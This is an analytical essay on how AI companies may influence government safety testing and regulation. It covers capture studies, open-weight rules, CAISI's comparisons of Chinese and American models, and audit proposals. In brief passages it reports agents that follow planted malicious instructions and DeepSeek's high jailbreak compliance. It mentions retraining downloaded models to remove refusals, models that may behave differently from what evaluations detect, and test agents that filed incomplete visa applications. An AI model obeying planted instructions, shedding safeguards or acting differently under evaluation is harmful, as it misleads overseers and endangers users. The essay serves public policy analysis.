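Academic work on industry influence over AI policy is recent, and little of it concerns testing. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly American and included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and think-tank staff. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a table of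 ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts pointed to agenda-setting, that is, steering officials towards some problems, measurements or kinds of rule and away from others. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Some experts worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's would set the agenda for regulation, and something close to this later happened with risk thresholds. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

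Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority feared weak rules or none at all, and only three interviews touched on companies using policy to limit competition. One of those experts said AI companies had not yet made enough money for that to be a goal. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

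These interviews took place six months before the US institute announced its first agreements with developers, so they provide no direct evidence about government testing. The counts show how many experts considered a tactic important after seeing it in a table, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The first expert's point about money is also outdated, since the leading developers now have very large revenues.

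Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and looked for them in 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from articles they had collected and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two researchers labelled each article independently. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35, and each pair then settled its differences by discussion. In the end they counted 249 instances and found no mechanism in 11 articles.

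The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The labels also record what a company did regardless of the outcome, so a meeting with an official would count even if the official then ignored the company. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not show any effect on regulation.

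Their method was also likely to miss government testing. The Reuters search covered three periods, and the US agreements of August 2024 and the joint tests that autumn fell between them. Headlines also had to contain a word from a list that included OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic or any word for testing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which looks for industry influence in six Senate hearings, is about legislation too.

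The two sets of results are reasonable evidence that developers try to influence AI policy. But neither study compares how much a particular standard burdens different developers, and without that comparison we can't say that the standard suits OpenAI better than a rival.

### What the rules ask of an open-weight developer

The standards most plausibly burden rivals that release open-weight models, because filters like Anthropic's nuclear classifier work only on computers the developer controls.

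Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, train equally capable models, and both models reach a risk tier that calls for stronger safeguards. Alder sells access through its own servers and adds a filter that stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. Birch had planned to publish its model for download. It can put the same filter on its own website, but people who download the model can leave the filter out and retrain the model to stop refusing. Birch may therefore have to cancel its release while Alder can sell its model, even though both models got the same test scores.

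Actual provisions do not all work against Birch:

| Provision | Developer that hosts its model | Developer that publishes the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: suggested safeguards include filtering requests and answers, and limiting access to vetted users | Can do both, and tighten them later | Can do both only for the copy it hosts |
| EU Code: another suggestion is to hold back the parameters at first | Already does so | Has to delay its release |
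| California's SB 53: the framework must cover safeguards and whether they are adequate | Can rely on filters, monitoring and refusals | Has to rely mainly on training and the choice of data |
| SB 53: the framework must cover the security of unreleased parameters | Applies for as long as the parameters stay private | Stops applying on publication |
| SB 53: the developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | Will probably notice through monitoring | May never find out |

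The last two provisions are less demanding for the open-weight developer. The Code's list of safeguards also only gives examples, and signatories are meant to take account of how they distribute a model. But the safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them, including by retraining, and anyone can keep trying on a published model for as long as they like. The EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

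These rules therefore suit developers that host their models. It is much less clear that the rules go against the public interest, because releasing a model's weights carries different risks from hosting it. If someone finds a way to use the model for an attack, Birch cannot recall its model, while Alder can change its filter the same afternoon. A rule that ignored this difference would favour open-weight developers at the public's expense.

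The complaint is stronger when a better model is already free to download. If a European company withholds a model weaker than one from Alibaba, it loses customers and prevents very little harm. The exception in the EU Code's security rules rests on the same reasoning. A regulator that still demanded a delay would need another reason.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives a more general reason for concern. He argues that lawmakers tend to react to new technology with specialised rules that entrench incumbents and lock in early designs, and that general law on matters such as fraud and injury is usually adequate. In AI, the early design would be a model behind its developer's own filters. His evidence comes from earlier cases such as the printing press and comic books, so it is a reason to look for the problem in AI testing but doesn't show that it has occurred there.

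### Cut-offs, and the incumbents that opposed the rules

SB 53 covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times outsiders' estimates for GPT-4, so it doesn't apply to most start-ups. Of the developers it covers, only those that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, must publish a framework. The others have fewer duties, such as publishing basic information about new models.

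The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, with no exemption for developers with little revenue. The Code makes some allowances for small firms, but a young European company could still have duties that California would not impose on it.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that rules triggered by computing power favour large firms, which can absorb the costs of reporting, secure facilities and working with evaluators, while smaller developers and public-interest researchers often cannot. For example, a hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. Gupta and Reddie write mainly about American export policy and President Biden's 2023 order, which used the 10²⁶ threshold.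 Their objection is weaker against a law that also has a revenue test.

They also report evidence to the contrary. Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, by making efficient use of chips that complied with US export controls. An efficient newcomer can stay under a computing threshold that OpenAI has crossed, and so avoid duties that OpenAI has to meet.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047. Birhane and colleagues report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg are behind tens of millions of dollars in political spending to promote "industry-friendly policies". Companies would not normally pay to stop rules they expected to protect them from competitors.

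But a company can oppose a law and still like the tests, as OpenAI's support for a stronger CAISI suggests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into rules, because they would not have to spend more while their competitors would have to reach the same level. Under SB 53, those competitors would be other large developers rather than start-ups.

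Meta is not among the companies whose agreements CAISI has announced, it built much of its reputation in AI on open-weight models, and it refused to sign the EU Code. Its opposition is consistent with the standards favouring the developers tested first, but also with a general dislike of regulation, as Meta has resisted many rules unrelated to AI tests.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published three comparisons of Chinese and American models before the halt in June 2026:

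| | September 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek's V4 Pro |
| American models | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss; Anthropic's Opus 4 | GPT-5, gpt-oss and Opus 4 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini; Anthropic's Opus 4.6 |
| Ability | Best American model ahead on almost every benchmark | Behind leading American models on hacking and software tasks | About eight months behind |
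| Cost | One American model 35% cheaper on average for similar performance | No comparison | DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |

All the American models in the table come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that signed first. Google's models were on public sale, so CAISI could have included them. The eight-month figure was calculated from a wider set of 35 models, but readers of the main scores will take these two companies to represent American AI.

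The starkest differences were in security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

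Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the September report showed that "American AI dominates", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Commerce secretaries are supposed to promote American products, but a testing body that answers to one will struggle to look neutral.

The jailbreaking comparison also needs care because it combines American models of different kinds. One of them, gpt-oss, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. A separate score for gpt-oss would show whether the gap comes from the way DeepSeek trains its models or from a general weakness of open-weight models. CAISI also tested for Chinese government messages but not for American ones, which was predictable because its instructions were to look for malign foreign influence.

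Other results were less favourable to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports scores in which the Chinese model beat gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks and Opus 4 on three. In May, CAISI found DeepSeek cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on most of the tasks it compared, roughly the opposite of its September finding. CAISI would not have published either result if it only wanted to help American developers.

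The May report attracted an argument about method. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI judged it to be about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives scores on nine benchmarks, and simple averages of those scores show where the disagreement lies:

| Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
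|---|---|---|---|
| Six on science, mathematics and fixing software | 91.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Three on hacking, translating programs and abstract reasoning | 76.0% | 56.3% | 40.7% |

DeepSeek's model is slightly ahead of Anthropic's on the first six tests and well behind on the three in the second row. CAISI put together two of those three, a set of hacking puzzles and PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. The questions in PortBench and the abstract reasoning test are not public.

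DeepSeek may have trained its model with the well-known public tests in mind, which would inflate its scores on them. The mathematics tests may also have become too easy to separate good models, since every model in the table scored above 90% on them. In either case the three harder tests are more informative, and CAISI was right to include them. The size of the lag in months still depends on how much weight they get. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and another sensible weighting would have produced a different number.

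Critics online went further. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a post on a minor technology site, describes a popular thread that called NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek a "hit piece". The complaint was that private tests work against open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare for them. This objection is weak as it stands, because private tests are designed so that nobody can prepare for them. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results.

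The objection would be stronger if American developers could see the test questions. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented processors, so its questions did not have to pass through DeepSeek's systems. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 normally run only on servers that their developers control or approve. If CAISI tested them there, OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have logged the questions, a risk that also worries the British institute. NIST does not explain what it did to prevent this, and a brief explanation would answer the critics.

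CAISI took other steps to be fair to DeepSeek. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for mistakes. It also gave every model the same agent software and the same computing budget. Using the same software can still penalise a model that it suits badly, as the institutes found with o1 in 2024. DeepSeek's engineers were not there to point out such a problem.

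The reports suited OpenAI and Anthropic, which could show customers an official finding that a cheap rival was behind and less secure. There is little sign that either company caused the reports. President Trump directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, and the methods look mostly sound. The public lost more when CAISI stopped publishing in June. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By September it was ninth. CAISI offered no public check on either ranking.

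### A ban by country of origin

Chinese developers may soon face US restrictions that apply however well their models score on tests. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. It calls for banning the models from federal systems and federal contract work, and for removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek.

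Chinese companies have no way to respond to this ban, unlike a test standard, which a developer can meet by improving its model. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, so even an excellent test result would not help.

American developers would gain from the ban, but some of their customers would be worse off. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot. The committee says that American companies choose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. If the committee is right about hidden risks, the public may still be better off with the ban. The proposal does not simply favour the companies tested first, because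 its first group of recommendations, on building an American alternative, would help open-weight developers that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The report also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The FBI, the NSA and CISA made a similar accusation in September. Much of the evidence, such as records of fraudulent accounts, must come from the American companies whose models the Chinese developers allegedly copied, so those companies have some influence over the case for restricting their rivals. The accusation may still be true, and officials can check account records more easily than opinions about risk.

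### Cooperation did not protect Anthropic

Anthropic has long cooperated with government testers, including through its 2024 agreement with the US institute and its work with the nuclear agency. The Commerce Department still imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026.

CAISI belongs to the same department, but more senior people made the decision. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that the first discussions of how to respond to Mythos included the national cyber director, the Treasury and commerce secretaries, Commerce's export control chief and several White House aides. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access to the models.

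This is good evidence against the simple theory that the first developer to cooperate gains the government's protection. Anthropic lost foreign business, at least for a time, while its American rivals and Chinese open-weight developers kept theirs, and a government captured by Anthropic would not usually put it at such a disadvantage.

The episode is much weaker evidence about the tests themselves. CAISI's methods could still suit Anthropic's models, because the officials who restricted those models apparently paid little attention to CAISI's findings. Business leaders reportedly had influence over the decision, so another company could have influenced it. If a competitor had asked for the restrictions to win Anthropic's customers, that would be a clear example of capture, but there is no public evidence that one did.

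### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture in American AI policy came from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears about AI, Sacks wrote on X that the company was pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture by spreading fear. He held Anthropic mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. He later accused it of using Democratic-run states to bring in AI rules by the back door.

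Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly a week after the first accusation. He said the company agreed with the administration on many points, had praised the AI Action Plan and would prefer a single federal standard to a collection of state laws. Anthropic had supported SB 53, he said, because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, and the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

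Sacks was right that Anthropic had influence, as the company's later account of its aims confirms. His claim that start-ups are the victims is harder to defend, because the revenue threshold exempts nearly all of them. The rules could still hurt some start-ups indirectly, if they led a large developer to stop publishing open-weight models that those start-ups build on. Anthropic competes with those models, and the exemption Amodei cited does not cover the large developers that publish them.

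Amodei's answer about customers is also incomplete, because a company can value start-ups as customers and still welcome rules that its larger rivals find expensive. Anthropic already had a published safety framework when SB 53 passed, so it had less work to do than a competitor without one. Any company that had adopted good practices early for honest reasons would have had the same advantage.

Neither man offered evidence to settle whether the law departed from the public interest. Sacks treated state regulation as harmful, and Amodei treated transparency about dangerous models as plainly useful. A reader who already agrees with one of them about regulation will find his account of Anthropic's motives convincing. Both also had something at stake, since Sacks was campaigning against state AI laws and Amodei runs a company the rules affect.

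Anthropic's support for a rule that burdened it more than its competitors would be better evidence of its motives than either statement. SB 53 is a poor example of such a rule, because it mostly required what the company was already doing.

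## Proposals for reducing developers' influence over testing

OpenAI and Anthropic both called for rules stricter than SB 53 in June 2026. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to test the most capable models before their public release. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Both dates come from *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint that Khan (2026) wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

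Anthropic's plan would remove the company's final say over its own releases. That makes the plan better evidence of good faith than the company's support for SB 53, although its rivals would lose the same power. Anthropic's plan is not law. Other proposals would assign testing to private auditors, federally funded research centres or an industry-funded body.

### A compulsory test with a deadline

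OpenAI's blueprint would prevent developers from refusing to hand over a model, which would remove one important way they influence testing. Developers would also have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. It would have to finish testing by a deadline set by law, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

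Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI has the least spare capacity. Suppose the deadline is 45 days, each test takes 21 days, and CAISI has one team. If three developers submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first test on day 21 and the second on day 42. The third test would take until day 63, so that model goes on sale on day 45, three days into its test. A second team would solve the problem, and so would the time-limited extension Khan suggests. With 21 extra days, the third developer would wait 18 days longer, and CAISI would finish the test before the model went on sale.

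A deadline also gives a developer a reason to be slow. If its engineers take ten days to fix a fault in the test version, CAISI loses ten days. The European Medicines Agency deals with this by pausing its review deadline while a drug company answers its questions, and Congress could copy that rule.

The blueprint would still let developers influence testing methods. CAISI would work with them to develop its measurements, including measurements of how much AI is speeding up its own development, for which no accepted method exists. Khan considers this the developers' most durable source of influence in the plan, because benchmarks determine what a neutral law means in practice. She would accept technical advice from companies if CAISI publishes its methods, outsiders validate them and CAISI has the final say over the text.

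### Private auditors under the congressional draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. According to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026), the draft includes a testing requirement for large developers, which appears to be an audit by a private firm. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office assigns CAISI to evaluate AI systems but lists no duty on developers to submit models to it before release. Khan's objection about the deadline therefore applies to OpenAI's plan but not to this draft.

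CAISI would instead license "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one, give it sufficient access to company materials, and let it judge whether their safety frameworks reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The organizations would audit developers twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

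The draft's audits would improve on SB 53, under which a developer can write a weak framework and fully comply with it, because an auditor could say that the framework was inadequate. But the draft would not force a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, as Transformer points out. Auditors would send their reports to CAISI and to state attorneys general who asked for them. The official summary mentions no public version.

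The developer would choose its auditor from CAISI's list. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence for a material failure of independence or for obsolete methods, which is a serious threat to a firm that depends on the licence. The draft would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. That would encourage firms to enter a risky line of work but remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be strict.

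Khan asks whether private firms are needed, since only about five companies build frontier models. Even if the revenue test covered eight companies, two audits each per year would come to sixteen, plus any the director requested. Government staff could plausibly do that work, and they would not depend on the companies for fees. CAISI would need money to hire them. The draft authorises $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and lets CAISI collect fees from auditors and large developers, so CAISI too could take some industry money.

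The draft would override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. If CAISI took 18 months to license its first auditor, developers would spend half of those three years without the state rules or a federal audit. Khan makes a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint.

The breadth of this override left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, according to Transformer. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a narrower bill that a House committee advanced in June, calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy Department, which has the nuclear expertise but also a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

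Prospects for legislation may improve in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that President Trump opposed would need about 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, who wants strong legislation, thinks Republicans are more likely to provide those votes for incident reporting or whistleblower protections than for a strict testing law.

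### Who picks the auditor

Illinois lawmakers had just passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, when the federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Unlike SB 53, SB 315 has an audit rule. OpenAI's blueprint treats the Illinois bill as part of a consensus that Congress should adopt, and would have each large developer hire an outside auditor every year. Developers would therefore choose and pay their own auditors.

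California legislators have proposed oversight of the auditors themselves. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would make bad auditors easier to identify, but a company could still choose a lenient one with a clean record. SB 813, from the same year, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits.

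SB 813 resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of them, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so the idea came partly from inside a developer. Private regulators would have some advantages over a government, since they can pay engineers more and change their methods without waiting for a legislature.

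One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator finds six problems in a model, a lenient one finds two, and each problem costs $3 million to fix. Choosing the strict regulator would cost the developer $12 million more, which it would pay only if customers, insurers or courts valued that regulator's certificate enough to make up the difference.

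Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent lenient regulation by withdrawing the licence of any regulator that misses its targets. That works if officials can measure the results, as they can with road deaths or lead in drinking water. But a lenient and a strict AI regulator might both go ten years without a catastrophe, and officials couldn't tell from the results which one had done its job.

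Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their emissions.

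The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. A second inspector can also repeat a measurement at the same chimney more easily than a second auditor can repeat a judgement about a safety framework. Still, a similar rule would be easy to add to the congressional draft. CAISI could assign auditors from its list and pay them from a fund that every large developer contributes to. Random assignment would make little difference at first, because few firms can do the work and several of them already work with developers.

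### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess models under Executive Order 14409. These independent organisations work mainly for the government under long contracts. The federation names MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity.

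Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees and have no stake in whether a particular model is covered. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models. These criteria would also limit developers' freedom to favour their best customers.

This would do more than any of the audit schemes to stop developers from influencing testing through payment. It would not address their influence through access, because they would still take part voluntarily. The centres could also find it hard to contradict the officials they work for. The NSA, which sets the classified threshold, is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint and pay the assessors.

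Federal funding doesn't guarantee distance from industry either. Los Alamos, a federally funded research centre, uses OpenAI's models on a classified network. The Software Engineering Institute wrote a paper with OpenAI in 2024 on evaluating language models for cybersecurity. That experience is a good reason to hire the institute, but its staff may share some of OpenAI's assumptions about what makes a good test.

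### A standards body paid for by industry

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body. Developers would at first give it their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, passing the assessment could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body would set and update the threshold above which a model counts as frontier-class, and start-up and university models below it would be exempt.

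Hassabis wants the board to consist of independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He wrote that the body's funding would need to be substantial and would "likely mostly come from industry". The body would develop its first tests in consultation with the leading developers and only "eventually" build private tests of its own. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a hostile blog post, argues that the industry funding and the consultation would give the developers influence over where the threshold falls even if none of their executives sat on the board.

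His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerages pay to police them. In 2024, regulatory fees from member firms made up $958.8 million, or 59%, of its $1.62 billion in operating revenue. Tech Trenches cites a study by the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. He found that FINRA had sanctioned only eighteen investment bankers, none for work on a public merger or a registered share offering.

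That finding would be stronger if it showed how much misconduct FINRA had missed. The comparison with FINRA also makes Hassabis's plan look better than it should in one respect. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which must belong to it to deal with the public, so no single firm can damage its budget by leaving. If five AI developers shared the costs of a voluntary body equally, each could threaten to withdraw a fifth of its income.

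A compulsory levy would remove most of that threat, because a developer would owe the same amount whether a report was damaging or flattering. The industry could still lobby over the size of the levy. Tech Trenches favors public funding instead, and would have the body write private tests from the first day. Public funding has its own weakness, as CAISI's small budget and sudden leadership changes show.

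### What six companies promised at the White House

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

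Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text, which also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The external auditor only has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so it could pass controls that are too weak. In the bread example, a college that planned one supervisor for every hundred ovens would pass if it had that many supervisors.

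According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the administration and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work before the standards are finished. Their early advice might improve the standards, but they would then be auditing companies against rules they had helped to write.

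The accord has one advantage over the bills: the companies have already agreed to it. It could give auditors access to internal systems this winter, years before any law would. A company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would also attract attention if the dismissal became known.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has recommended so far

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations, so its full report is due around February 2027. The work could then continue or pass to another body, according to TechRadar.

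So far the task force has concentrated on what happens after an incident. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), it told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and at its first formal meeting it asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design the reporting process. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

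The task force has also urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, so the claim needs a better source. The idea is sensible and has a precedent in aviation, where the FAA waives some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Prompt reports would give officials evidence about a model that a developer can't influence by helping to write the test questions. But the developer would still decide what counted as an incident unless the rules defined it.

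There is no public recommendation yet on who should choose or pay auditors, and the membership of the Super Intelligence Force could affect the answer. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Ferguson is the official who warned about "moat digging". Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has helped fund campaigns for industry-friendly AI policy. David Sacks is an outside participant.

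### The designs side by side

| Design | Who writes the test | Who pays | Who has access by right | Who publishes | Route closed | Route left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI test in OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with developers | Taxpayers | CAISI | The developer, which must disclose the findings | Refusing access | Shaping the methods; waiting out the deadline |
| Auditors in the congressional draft | The auditor, under a CAISI licence | The developer | The auditor | Nobody; reports go to CAISI and some state officials | Refusing access; setting a weak framework unchallenged | Choosing a lenient auditor |
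| Federally funded centres | The NSA and other agencies; the centres assess | Taxpayers | Nobody | NIST, but only the criteria for trusted partners | Paying the assessor | Refusing access |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with developers at first | Mostly industry | Nobody at first | Unclear | Setting one's own threshold | Funding; shaping the first tests |
| Competing private regulators | Each regulator | The developer | The regulator the developer hires | Depends on the licence | Overloading a small agency | Choosing a lenient regulator |
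| White House accord | Each company and its auditor | The developer | Nobody | Nobody; reports go to the board | Working with no outside check at all | Choosing and paying the auditor; setting the standards |

None of the six proposals would let the outside tester block a release, though Hassabis's body could gain that power later. Congress could combine several of them by giving CAISI a right of access, paying federal research centres to help with the tests and raising the money through a levy. Developers' influence over methods is the hardest to remove, because even a publicly funded tester can get experience of building frontier models only from people who have worked with a developer.

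### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA, which Anthropic chose as a model, must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At the start of the 737 MAX programme, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

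Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's safety engineers did not fully understand the change when they certified the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators later published, 39% of the employees who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure.

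Congress still lets the FAA delegate certification work to company employees, but a law passed in December 2020 requires the agency to approve each of them and prohibits companies from interfering with them. The same rule would be useful for AI auditors. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software, is also a good argument for retesting, because officials had looked at an early version and the dangerous one came later. AI developers similarly keep changing their models after a test, and OpenAI's blueprint rightly calls for clear rules on when a new version needs another evaluation.

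The comparison fails because the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX and chose how much of the work to delegate, whereas CAISI has no certification power to delegate. Investigators could also establish what had gone wrong because aviation has wreckage, flight recorders and decades of standards. Delegation doesn't always end badly, since American airlines had an excellent safety record under it for years.

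### Banks that estimated their own risk

Clayton has pointed to the Federal Reserve's approach to risk management as a model for AI, according to Hindustan Times. Bank supervisors have tried letting companies measure their own risk. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, once a supervisor had approved the models. A bank that reported safer loans needed less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

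*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German loans by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that banks systematically understated risk on loans covered by their own models, and understated it more when they had more to gain. The same banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated. Large banks, which could afford the models, gained at the expense of smaller ones. SB 53 raises a similar concern because it also lets large companies define how they measure their own risk.

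Bank supervisors responded in 2017 by barring banks from using their own models to reduce their capital requirements below 72.5% of what a standard method would produce. If the standard method produces a requirement of $100 million and the bank's models produce $50 million, the bank must hold $72.5 million. AI regulators could set a similar minimum. If a developer reported that its model succeeded at 20% of a set of hacking tasks and CAISI's standard test gave 40%, the developer would have to plan its safeguards for a success rate of at least 29%.

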